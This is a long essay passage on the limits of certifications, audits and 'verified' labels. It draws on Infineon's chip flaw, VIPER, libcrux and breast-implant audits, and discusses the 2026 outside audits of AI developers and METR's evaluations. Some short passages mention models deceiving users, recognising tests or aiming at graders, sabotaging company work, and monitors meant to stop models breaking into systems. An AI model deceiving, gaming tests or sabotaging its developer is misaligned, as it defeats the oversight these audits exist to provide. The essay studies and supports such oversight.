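The flaw had survived for 14 years and about 80 evaluations. If each evaluation had an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all 80 would miss it would be 0.9⁸⁰, or about one in 4,600. So either each evaluation had a much smaller chance of finding it, or the evaluations tended to miss the same things.

There are good reasons to suspect a common-cause failure. Many of the evaluations covered successive versions of one cryptographic library, and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) issued all but two of the certificates that Roche lists. The evaluators may also have shared a belief that the algorithm was safe, which would have given them little reason to spend weeks attacking it. Roche knew of no earlier attack of this kind on it, and he quotes a 2020 paper in which Aldaya, García and Brumley wrote that it was considered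 safe in a similar setting.

The evaluation laboratories missed the flaw even though they see the chip's source code, which Roche didn't have. He bought a programmable card with a similar chip and worked out the algorithm from its electromagnetic signals. The project took two years, with long breaks, and he abandoned it in the summer of 2023 before returning to it in 2024. A laboratory working to a client's deadline probably couldn't have done the same. Once an attack is published, other people can also try to confirm it. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes work at the security company NCC Group to reproduce this one.

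### The case for certifiers

These three cases are well known because the certifiers failed, so they are weak evidence of how often certifiers fail. People rarely hear about a dangerous design that a manufacturer fixed because an examiner objected. After the House report, the FAA said that its certification processes had "consistently produced safe aircraft designs", according to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*. The FAA was defending itself, but even the committee acknowledged in its report that aviation had become much safer over the previous two decades.

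Specialists with proper access can also check things that nobody else can. When Infineon offered Roche a repaired chip, he declined to test it. He thought it would be hard to confirm without the source code that Infineon had done what it said, so he left the check to laboratories that could read the code. He considered them better placed than he was to do it, even though he had just shown that such laboratories had missed the flaw for 14 years. Roche also advises people to keep using affected devices instead of switching to ones without a secure element. His attack requires physical access, expensive equipment and technical skill, and login tokens mainly protect people against fake websites.

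Checks can also work well when someone carries them out. In Gujarat, repeat visits were part of a package that removed most false reports. The French inspectors found PIP's fraud in two days, after TÜV's audits had missed it for more than seven years.

### Questions to ask about a certifier

Someone who can't repeat the examination can still find out how the certifier works.

| Question | What went wrong | A better arrangement |
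|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Plants in Gujarat paid less than an honest audit cost. | A common fund pays a fixed fee that covers the work. |
| Who chooses the certifier? | PIP appointed TÜV, and Boeing's own employees acted for the FAA. | The regulator assigns certifiers, preferably at random. |
| What may it see, and what must it look at? | TÜV had no general duty to examine implants or invoices. | It sees the product, the source code and the raw records, and can arrive unannounced. |
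| Does anyone repeat its work? | About 80 evaluations missed the flaw in Infineon's chips, nearly all of them under one certification body. | Other people repeat a random sample, using different methods. |
| What does it lose if it is wrong? | Auditors in Gujarat could lose their licence, but the regulator barely looked at their reports. | Its pay depends on accuracy, and it runs a real risk of losing its licence or paying damages. |

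It can be hard to find out what a certifier stands to lose. PIP went bankrupt, and its insurance covered only €3 million, or about €460 for each victim, according to *Responsabilité de l'Etat et dispositifs médicaux*, so the victims turned to TÜV. In 2013 a court in Toulon ordered TÜV to pay €3,000 to each claimant, but German courts had rejected similar claims, as National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reports. The EU court confirmed that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but left the conditions for liability to national law. The same certificate could therefore expose TÜV to very different penalties depending on where a patient sued.

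A lawyer for the victims estimated that 400,000 women could each claim €15,000, or €6 billion in total. A certifier facing such a bill has a strong reason to examine products more carefully, but also to promise as little as possible. TÜV maintained that it could not have discovered the fraud through the tasks the rules gave notified bodies. Anyone relying on a certificate therefore needs to know what the certifier undertook to examine, as well as what it would have to pay.

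Few certifiers will do well on the questions about who pays and who chooses. In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited organization hired the auditor directly, and auditors of AI developers often work under similar arrangements. Repeat checks are less effective in such a market because an auditor with a reputation for leniency can still attract clients. A reputation for accuracy may also be worth something, since even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that more accurate auditors could charge more.

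## Judging the outside evaluators of AI systems

AI developers have largely judged the safety of their own models, though some have let outside groups run tests before release. In 2026 governments and companies made several plans to give outsiders a larger role, but many details are still undecided, including who may act as an auditor.

### Six companies promise to hire auditors

On 29 September 2026 leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, whose administration uses that term for AI in general. The accord is two pages long. As Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should set up four layers of checks:

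1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and oversees the repairs.

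The auditor's job is to judge the controls, which is narrower than judging the model. Suppose a company's monitor reliably flags any attempt by its model to break into another computer. If the company has no control for deception, an auditor could confirm that the monitor works without learning how often the model deceives its users.

On 3 December the White House announced dates. The companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That phrase may describe a broader job than the accord does, or it may just be loose wording. The companies must also have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committee meet by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors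 to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

The deadline for hiring an auditor thus comes a month before the deadline for the standards. Auditors might spend that month helping to write them, but they would then be checking their own work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns about this kind of conflict and complains that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her complaint seems right, even though her firm sells accredited AI assessments and would probably gain from stricter rules about qualifications.

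| Question | Settled by early December 2026 | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks and pays the auditor? | Each company hires its own. | Whether anybody can reject its choice |
| What must the auditor examine? | Whether the internal controls work | Which models, and with what access |
| Against what standard? | Each company must have minimum internal standards. | Whether the standards will be public or similar across companies |
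| Who sees the result? | The board committee | Whether the government or the public will |
| What happens if the controls fail? | The company should fix them. | Whether it would face any penalty |

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. The White House's AI task force has commissioned a report on several kinds of AI risk, including "model control and accountability". The task force began a 120-day term in mid-October, Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. The auditors may therefore start work before the government has decided what it wants from them.

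### Government tests with unpublished rules

The US government also tests some models itself. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government early access to their models. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, explains that the government gets up to 30 days with a model before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. These partners then get early access, partly to help protect critical infrastructure. A rejected draft allowed 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14.

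In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so an outsider who hears that the government has tested a model doesn't know which dangers the testers looked for or what result would have made them object. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) lists protecting information systems and American intellectual property among the order's stated aims, so the tests may provide little evidence about other harms.

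It is also unclear how voluntary the framework is, because past government interventions give developers a good reason to volunteer. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes two of them. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

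Government testers don't depend on a developer for their pay, but they can come under political pressure. The government's testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is an independent division of the Commerce Department. In November, *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026) reported that a White House office had asked CAISSI officials to report to it informally. This gives officials who want a model released quickly, or delayed, a more direct line to the people testing it, though it doesn't show that anyone has changed a test result.

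People question the independence of private evaluators for other reasons. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some of them for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long funded work on AI risk. Such ties might make an evaluator more inclined to find danger, while payment from the developer might have the opposite effect, so a reader would want to know about both.

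### European certificates that makers give themselves

The European Union's AI Act specifies more exactly who must check what. Before selling a high-risk AI system, its maker must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements for such things as data quality, human oversight and accuracy. Whether a system counts as high-risk depends mostly on its use, so a simple program that ranks job applicants can qualify.

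| System | Who assesses it | Duties start |
|---|---|---|
| AI for hiring, education, credit scoring and most other uses on the Act's list | The maker | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The maker, if it fully applies recognized standards that cover the requirements; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already need outside assessment, such as many medical devices | Usually a notified body, under the existing rules for that product | 2 August 2028 |

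Notified bodies are certifiers, as TÜV Rheinland was for breast implants. The duties were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them, largely because the technical standards weren't ready.

When a maker assesses its own system, it checks its quality management, compares its technical documents with the Act's requirements, and confirms that it developed the system as the documents describe. It then signs a declaration and adds the CE mark. The mark on a hiring tool will therefore usually mean that the maker vouches for its own product. The maker can be fined if the declaration is wrong, but no outsider has to examine the tool before it goes on sale.

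A notified body examines the quality system and the technical documents, gets access to the data used for training and testing, and can run its own tests. If all other reasonable means have proved insufficient, it can demand access to the trained model, including its parameters.

The "recognized standards" in the table matter because of a rule called presumption of conformity. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the European Commission's request. Once the EU has listed such a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a system that follows it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, though they can still show otherwise with evidence. If a standard required makers to measure a system's accuracy but not to measure it separately for different groups, a face recognition system could meet it and benefit from the presumption while often misidentifying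 older people. The presumption saves makers from each interpreting the law alone, but anyone relying on it is trusting the committee that wrote the standard.

The large models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude come under a separate part of the Act. Developers of the most capable ones must evaluate them and reduce serious risks, but the models don't need a CE mark or assessment by a notified body. European certificates therefore mostly don't cover the models that worried the White House.

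### How much an evaluator gets to see

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show how thorough an audit was. At the first level, outsiders examine particular systems for a limited time, with limited access, and rely heavily on what the company tells them. This resembles the best current practice. At higher levels, auditors see more of the company's non-public information and rely less on its statements. At the fourth level, they check continuously and allow for the possibility that the company is deceiving them, which could give enough confidence for a treaty between rival states. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline for developers of frontier AI (the most capable models), and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them.

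The access an evaluator needs depends on the question, as these examples show.

| Question | Access needed |
|---|---|
| How does the product answer its customers? | The same access as a customer |
| What could someone do after getting past its safeguards? | A version without them |
| Did the model recognize the test, or aim at the grader? | Its written reasoning and details of its training |
| Do staff follow the company's safety rules? | Internal records and interviews |
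| Is the company hiding a model or a bad result? | Continuing access to its computers and records that it can't selectively withhold |

Published reports mostly concern the first three rows. METR, the evaluator that estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025. OpenAI let METR read the model's reasoning and answered a checklist of questions about matters METR couldn't observe, such as how the company had trained the model. METR's conclusions depended partly on those answers. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve the report before publication. METR disclosed this requirement, so readers could take it into account, but they couldn't see what METR would have written without it.

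When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, it saw passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. This access let METR judge whether those passages supported the report's conclusion, but Anthropic still wrote the report and chose the evidence. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation will create meaningful oversight.

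Developers have good reasons to restrict evaluators' access to their models. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without safeguards, and an evaluator's computers may be easier to break into than the developer's. As a compromise, evaluators usually work on the developer's premises or systems under a confidentiality agreement. They then depend on the developer's staff to explain what they are looking at and tell them what else exists.

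### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that the company and the researchers disagree about why they were fired.

OpenAI called it a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

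The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what OpenAI said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still pass on something a reasonable policy protects. A company can also enforce such a policy more strictly when the information embarrasses it. Deciding between them would require knowing what the three shared, which rule it broke, and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches before.

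Even if OpenAI was right, the dismissals could make its remaining staff more careful about what they tell evaluators. An evaluator would find this hard to notice, because it doesn't know what staff would otherwise have told it. One remedy is an evaluation agreement that states who may talk to the evaluator, about what, and with what protection.

The law is of limited help here. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in 2025, protects some employees of AI developers who report serious dangers. The people they may tell include the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain colleagues, but not private evaluators such as METR.

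### Checking a company against its own rules

Advanced AI models have no agreed safety standard comparable to a building code for bridges, so an auditor often has to compare a developer's conduct with the developer's own promises. California's law likewise requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, but largely lets them decide what the framework contains. Other governments may copy California's approach, and in *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect the state's choices in applying the law to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

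Such an audit can rank companies in the wrong order. Suppose one developer promises to test every new model before its own staff use it, but misses one model in 20. Another promises to test models only before public release, and always does. The first fails its audit and the second passes, although the first tests more. A developer that expects an audit therefore has a reason to promise less, just as TÜV had reason to commit to as little as possible.

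Auditors also have trouble with vague rules, such as Anthropic's threshold of "dramatic" acceleration of research. They could confirm that the company followed its procedure for judging the measured figure, but not that its judgment was right.

These audits can still expose a company that says it runs a test and doesn't, and they make it harder for a company to quietly break a published promise. They also give outsiders reliable facts for criticizing the rules, but only if the rules and the main findings are public. Neither the accord nor the December timetable includes a promise to publish them.

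A common standard would solve part of the problem. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body that would test advanced models before deployment, according to Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. The idea came from an essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who took the US financial industry's self-regulator as a model. Such a body could stop a developer from choosing an easier test than its rivals. But if developers wrote the standard together, they might all leave out a danger that would be expensive to fix. The standard would also need frequent revision, since AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, as Krywko notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

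The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of assessments could protect AI companies more than it protects people. For example, a company sued after an accident might defend itself with a favourable audit that only checked whether it had followed its own rules.

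## Reading a label that says "verified", "audited" or "certified"

Most people who rely on a check see only a short label, such as a badge on a software page or a line in a brochure, and not the theorem, audit report or test results behind it. Even if the label is true, they may think it covers much more than anyone checked.

Hülsing and Oliveira (2024), in *Formally-Verified Post-Quantum Cryptography*, explain that "formally verified" can refer to a proof that a cryptographic design is secure, that a program follows the design, or that the program's running time doesn't depend on its secrets. A library can have any one of these proofs without the others.

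Another reason is that a theorem usually has the form "if A, then B", and people who summarize it tend to keep B and drop A. This happened in the 1980s with a processor meant for aircraft and nuclear power stations.

### A processor sold as proved correct

The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a research station of the British Ministry of Defence, designed the VIPER microprocessor for uses where failure could kill people. Promotional material described it as the first commercial microprocessor with "a formal specification and a proof that the chip conforms to it". Another advertisement claimed a proof for the design of the individual logic gates.

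In *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, Cohn objected to both claims. She had done the formal proofs herself at the University of Cambridge. RSRE had described VIPER at four levels of detail, and the proofs were supposed to connect them.

| Level | What it describes | How far the proof got |
|---|---|---|
| Top | What each instruction does to the memory and registers | This was the specification. |
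| Major state | The sequence of events that carries out each instruction | Cohn proved that it matches the top level. |
| Block | Units such as the arithmetic unit, and how data moves between them | Cohn worked out what the blocks do for each instruction, but did not prove that this matches the top level. |
| Gates | The logic circuits | RSRE compared them with the block level by simulation. |

The one finished proof showed little about the processor's arithmetic. The two levels it connected used the same expression for the arithmetic unit, so it could be completed without examining what that unit computes. A proof involving the block level would have required this, because operations are defined differently there. For example, the top level defines addition by cutting a 34-bit sum down to 32 bits, while the block level cuts down a 33-bit sum. Brock and Hunt (1991), in *Report on the Formal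 Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, a review for NASA, consider it fairly obvious that these give the same result, but other cases were far less clear. They praised the project but concluded that "VIPER has not been formally verified".

The proofs also depended on assumptions. VIPER stops if the memory fails to respond in time, and an operator can reset the processor. The top-level specification left out both features, so no proof against it could show that they work. Cohn also had to assume that neither a timeout nor a reset occurred during an instruction. A formal theorem states these assumptions after the word "if", but Cohn warned that advertisements and other informal summaries can easily omit them.

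The link to the physical chip was weak too. Before Cohn began work on the block level, the manufacturer had built chips and sellers were advertising them. Her proofs exposed minor errors in RSRE's specifications that the chips did not have, probably because the manufacturer had worked from different design documents. This was lucky for VIPER's users, but it means a correct specification would have been limited evidence of a correct chip.

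In 1990 Teknis, an Australian company using VIPER to control railway signals and crossings, threatened legal action against the ministry for misrepresentation, according to a Computer Weekly article passed on in *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS* (Windley, 1990). It also threatened action against Charter Technologies, which held the licence to sell VIPER technology. Cohn's critical report had reached RSRE in May 1988, but Charter claimed that nobody showed it her findings until mid-1989. The ministry replied that the dispute was "a matter of interpretation of the words" and that no VIPER chip was known to have failed. Charter later sued the ministry, but went into liquidation before the case came to court.

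The controversy was partly a fundamental disagreement about the meaning of "proof", as *The fangs of the VIPER* (MacKenzie, 1991) argued. In a foreword to the NASA review, VIPER's project leader, John Kershaw, accepted Fetzer's point about physical devices, though he remained confident in the design. But only a very loose meaning of "proof" would cover the block level, where RSRE's designers had only read through Cohn's results and found no obvious errors.

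### Thirteen vulnerabilities in "verified" libraries

Cryspen, which makes the hax translation tool, also develops libcrux, a cryptographic library in Rust. Libcrux includes ML-KEM and ML-DSA, new standards for exchanging keys and signing messages that should resist attacks by quantum computers. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), which calls the company CE Labs, reports 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code, and one of these caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in specifications and proofs.

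Kobeissi has a commercial interest in this. His company, Symbolic Software, audits cryptographic code, and in May 2026 it published a competitor to hpke-rs. But the code he criticizes is public, so others can check his findings, and Cryspen has fixed several of the bugs.

Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen's libcrux* (2026) describes one of the nine. An ML-DSA signature contains a list of numbers. In the smallest version of the standard, a program that checks signatures must reject any signature unless every number in it is below 130,994, ignoring its sign. A programmer had doubled one constant, so libcrux used a limit of 262,066. The signature format can't hold a number above 131,072, so this check could never reject anything. A dishonest signer could have made signatures that libcrux accepted and other programs rejected. Cryspen had marked 27 modules for verification, including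 much of the arithmetic, but not the code that decides whether a signature is valid.

One of the four errors in specifications and proofs concerns rounding. To save space, ML-KEM shortens numbers to d bits and later expands them. The expanded value of x is 3,329x / 2^d, rounded to the nearest whole number. Because integer division rounds down, a programmer adds half the divisor, here 2^(d−1), before dividing. The formal specification instead added 1,664, which is correct for the opposite operation, where the divisor is 3,329, and was apparently copied from there. For d = 1 and x = 0, the specification gives 832 instead of 0.

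The Rust code was correct, so users got the right answers. Trying to prove that the code matched the specification would have failed and exposed the error in the specification. According to Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code*, Cryspen's build system accepted the relevant module without checking its proof, while the project's status page listed the module as verified for correctness.

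Kobeissi sorts the failures into five types. Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt* summarizes them, and Symbolic Software's posts give examples.

| Where the failure occurs | Example |
|---|---|
| Instructions specific to one kind of processor | On some ARM machines, replacement code for a missing instruction produced wrong hashes, so the same seed gave different keys on different computers. |
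| Code that calls the verified functions | A wrapper crashed the program when decryption failed, although the verified function inside it had correctly returned an error. |
| A specification that leaves out a practical need | Anyone could turn one valid ECDSA signature into a second one, which can confuse systems that use signatures to recognize duplicates. |
| Code that joins verified parts together | A step in generating Ed25519 keys came before hashing instead of after it, which removed five bits of randomness. |
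| The specification or proof itself | The rounding error in ML-KEM |

The last type is the most worrying for someone who trusts a label, because these errors are inside the part that the label covers. They aren't equally harmful, though. In one, a definition of multiplication computes x times x and ignores y. Symbolic Software argues that this error undermines every proof built on the definition. That seems too strong, because F*'s solver doesn't use the definition. It relies on separate, unproved statements, such as that multiplying by zero gives zero, which are true of ordinary multiplication. Proofs that use only such statements would probably still hold if the definition were corrected. But the statements contradict the current definition, so someone who used both could prove anything.

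### From a build file to a slogan

Someone who wanted to know whether libcrux's ML-KEM was verified could have found several answers, each narrower than the one before:

1. In its marketing, Cryspen offered "the highest level of assurance".
2. The ML-KEM page, Cryspen's *libcrux-ml-kem* (2024), carried a badge with the word "verified".
3. Below the badge, Cryspen listed the parts it had verified, in the portable code and in the version for Intel processors. The page also offered a version for ARM processors, called Neon, which was missing from that list.
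4. A linked status page gave a "yes" or "no" for each module. The portable serialization module, which turns numbers into bytes and back, had a "yes" for correctness.
5. The build file listed that module among the slow ones, whose proofs the build system accepted by default without checking them.

The unchecked proof for serialization relied on the false statement that every 12-bit number (0 to 4,095) fits into one bit. A comment at the top of the same file gave its status as "Lax", meaning that F* had not fully checked it. Cryspen had therefore published the correct status, but only someone who read the source code would have found it.

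Critics can also read a claim too broadly. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) begins with Cryspen's own phrases and takes them to mean that libcrux is "free of bugs". Later, the post puts "free of bugs" in quotation marks as Cryspen's claim, without citing where the company made it. If a specialist criticizing exaggeration reads "formally verified" this way, customers probably will too.

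Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied on 12 February 2026, a week after the first findings. He wrote that the guarantees cover only the verified modules, that libcrux was still a pre-release library, and that the company was making its documentation more precise. He acknowledged two recent bugs, both in unverified code, and added that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" so far.

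Within days Symbolic Software disclosed three errors in the ML-KEM specification and proofs, then added the multiplication error. Bhargavan's sentence is still defensible if "code" means the Rust programs that people run, since none of the four errors made those programs give a wrong answer. His statement that every change must re-verify all the code before Cryspen accepts it is harder to defend, because Symbolic Software found no automated run in the repository that switched on the slow proofs.

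In March Cryspen fixed two errors in checking ML-DSA signatures and credited the person who found them. A security notice in the GitHub Advisory Database also credits Kobeissi as the first to report two bugs in hpke-rs. One of them could cause nonces to repeat, the same failure that broke WPA2. The library counted messages with a 32-bit number, which returned to zero after about 4.3 billion messages. RustSec's *Nonce Reuse in HPKE Context* (2026) rates this bug critical, at 9.3 out of 10.

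The two sides were in dispute by then. Symbolic Software accuses Cryspen of blocking its account and then copying its fixes. flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post that takes Kobeissi's side, quotes Bhargavan as telling The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories". It also quotes the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who considered the nonce bug valid but thought the dispute increasingly looked like harassment of the maintainers.

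Kobeissi compared Cryspen's work with Amazon's verified cryptography and found the same types of failure in both, but Amazon documented its gaps systematically, ran its proofs automatically and was clearer about what the proofs covered.

Two Amazon engineers, Kostic and Chapman (2026), clearly list which properties are proved for C code and which for assembly code in their talk *Formally Verified Post-Quantum Cryptography at Scale*. For the C code, the proofs cover memory safety and type safety, which rule out errors such as reading outside an array. For the assembly code, they also cover functional correctness and running time that doesn't depend on secrets. The list for the C code doesn't include a proof that it computes the right answer. The engineers also describe a file on soundness, which covers whether the specifications match the requirements, whether the models match the real systems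 and whether the proof tools are sound. The talk's title is as broad as Cryspen's badge and includes none of these details.

### Do labels make people trust too much?

There is reasonable evidence that labels raise trust. Scharowski and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 about labels for AI systems. A label increased people's stated trust in AI and their willingness to use it whether the stakes were low or high, with a larger effect when they were high. Interviewees thought labels could ease worries about privacy but would do less to ease worries about a model's performance.

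This doesn't show that people trusted the systems too much, because an accurate label should raise trust. To find out whether trust rises too far, researchers have to compare it with how reliable the system really is, which a survey about described uses of AI can't do.

In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011), Benjamin Edelman compared the privacy seal that TRUSTe sold to many websites with data on which sites were safe. Sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The difference remained when he compared only complex commercial sites. He attributed it to lax standards combined with adverse selection, since sites that visitors have reason to distrust gain the most from buying a seal.

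Visitors who took the TRUSTe seal as a sign of safety were therefore mistaken, at least on average. But Edelman studied websites rather than their visitors' beliefs, and Scharowski and colleagues measured beliefs about a different kind of label. Together, the two studies make excessive trust plausible but don't show how common or how large it is. The VIPER case adds evidence from one customer, who was surprised. A seal that sites buy also differs from a machine-checked proof, which a company can't get just by paying a fee.

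A fairly simple experiment could directly test how a "verified" label affects trust in AI output. Researchers could show people a set of answers, some of them wrong, and label half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones "verified". If people accepted more of the wrong answers when they carried the label, the label would have raised trust too far in those cases. Other participants could see a label that stated exactly what somebody had verified, for example that the quotations were genuine but not that the conclusion followed. Comparing the two groups would show whether precise wording helps or whether people stop reading at the word "verified".

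### A label with seven entries

Cohn asked anyone who calls a system verified to state which features the proof leaves out, how detailed the models are, and what the proof assumes. The libcrux case shows that a label should also record whether anyone ran the check. The table turns these points into a label and applies it to the "verified" badge on libcrux's ML-KEM page. The last column is based on Symbolic Software's account of the code in February 2026 and on Cryspen's own documents.

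| Entry | What to state | Instead of "verified" |
|---|---|---|
| Property | What the check shows | The modules on an attached list can't crash, and they compute what Cryspen's F* specification prescribes. |
| Version | The exact files | The release number and a hash of the source code |
| Boundary | What the check covers and what it leaves out | The build doesn't check the proofs for portable serialization or for the main encryption module. The claim doesn't cover the Neon version for ARM processors. |
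| Assumptions | What must be true for the result to hold | The F* specification matches the published standard (it has two known errors). hax, F*, the Rust compiler and the processor's special instructions work as expected. |
| Checker | The tool and its settings | F* and its solver, with their version numbers, and with slow proofs switched off |
| Date | The last complete run | None on record with the slow proofs switched on |
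| Who ran it | The person or organization, and anyone who repeated it | Cryspen, plus the name of any outsider who has rerun the proofs |

Few people will read a table like this before installing a library, so the badge also needs a short version, such as "F* has checked Cryspen's proofs for the listed parts of this release. The list does not include encryption, serialization or the ARM version." This is less impressive than "verified", but it shows hurried readers the most surprising omissions.

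The version entry matters because fixes reach users at different times. VulnCheck's *libcrux before 0.0.6 Cryptographic Implementation Bug Fixes* (August 2026) covers a group of bugs that affect two parts of the library before version 0.0.6 and a third part before 0.0.7. Users who know only that Cryspen has fixed the bugs can't tell whether their own copy is safe.

Readers can also test a label that somebody else has written. Kobeissi proposes four steps that need only ordinary text-search tools:

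1. Search the source code and build files for modules that the checker skips.
2. Compare the formal specification with the published standard, especially its constants and limits.
3. Confirm that the proofs really go to the solver.
4. Compare the public claims with the build settings.

The second step requires some knowledge of cryptography, but the others mostly don't. In a talk, *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography*, Bhargavan tells users that they mostly don't have to read or understand the proofs, and that they can rerun them. Both points are fair, but rerunning the proofs with libcrux's default settings would have repeated the omission.

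The same seven entries work for audits and certificates. If an AI company's auditor has checked only some of its controls, the label should list those controls, the model version, the dates, and the dangers the auditor did not examine. The entry on who ran the check should also include who chose and paid the auditor or certifier.

Even careful, honest people sometimes forget to update labels they write by hand. Kobeissi therefore proposes that projects publish machine-readable lists of the modules, properties and processors that their completed proofs cover. If the build system had generated such a list from the proofs it had just checked, the entry for libcrux's serialization module would have changed from "yes" to "no" on the first run that skipped that module.

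## Estimating the trust that is left

A label can list everything a reader still has to believe without showing how much to worry about each item. One way to judge this is to give each belief a rough probability of being false and combine the probabilities, most simply by adding them.

### Adding up the doubts

Suppose someone wants to rely on a verified sorting program and assigns the following doubts to the six beliefs behind the claim "this system is verified". The numbers are invented for illustration.

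| Belief | Chance that it is false |
|---|---|
| Whoever ordered the check chose the right property. | 3% |
| The formal statement expresses that property. | 1% |
| The checker did not accept a bad proof. | 0.1% |
| The model matches the running system. | 2% |
| Someone ran the check on this version. | 0.5% |
| Whoever reports the result is honest and competent. | 0.5% |
| Sum | 7.1% |

If all six beliefs are true, the program does what its user needs, so it can fail the user only if at least one belief is false. The chance of that is at most the sum of the six beliefs' chances of being false, 7.1%. The true chance may be lower, because adding double-counts the cases in which two beliefs are false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits Patrick Suppes with the general result that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion is never greater than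 the sum of the uncertainties of its premises.

This holds whether or not the doubts are related. If they are independent, the chance that at least one belief is false is 6.9%, so adding the doubts up overstates it only slightly. If they overlap as much as possible, the chance equals the largest single doubt, 3%. Some overlap is likely, since a careless company may both choose the wrong property and check an old version.

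However, the sum covers only the beliefs on the list. Someone adding up the doubts about the Wi-Fi handshake proof in 2005 would probably have left out repeated nonces, so the total would have been too low.

Small doubts also add up quickly. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) studied part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. This part concerned whether a developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take the model offline within seven days. The conclusion depended on seven separate judgments, so being 95% confident in it would require being about 99.3% confident in each.

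Barrett and colleagues also tried lower example values, including 60%, 90% and 80% for the claims that rested directly on evidence. The doubts then added up to more than 100%, so the sum bound guaranteed no confidence. Multiplying the probabilities, which assumes that they are independent, gave 20%. A guarantee of zero means that the argument gives no assurance that the conclusion is true, not that the conclusion is false.

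### Two kernels and one bad proof

Running a second kernel should reduce the doubt about the checker, but the size of the reduction depends almost entirely on how much the two kernels' failures overlap. Suppose each kernel would wrongly accept a given bad proof with probability 0.001.

| What one assumes about the overlap | Chance that both accept the bad proof |
|---|---|
| Nothing | At most 0.001 |
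| 5% of each kernel's failures are shared. | About 0.00005 |
| The failures are independent. | 0.000001 |

With a 5% overlap, shared failures add 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005 to the pair's probability of failure, and coincidences among the other failures add less than 0.000001. The pair is therefore about 50 times as likely to fail as it would be if the kernels failed independently.

The philosopher Ernest Adams's refinement of the sum bound also yields the figure in the first row. It gives less weight to premises that back each other up. If either of two premises would be enough for the conclusion, each counts half. Half of 0.001 plus half of 0.001 is 0.001, the same as for one kernel. A second kernel lowers the figure only if something is known about how the two kernels' errors overlap.

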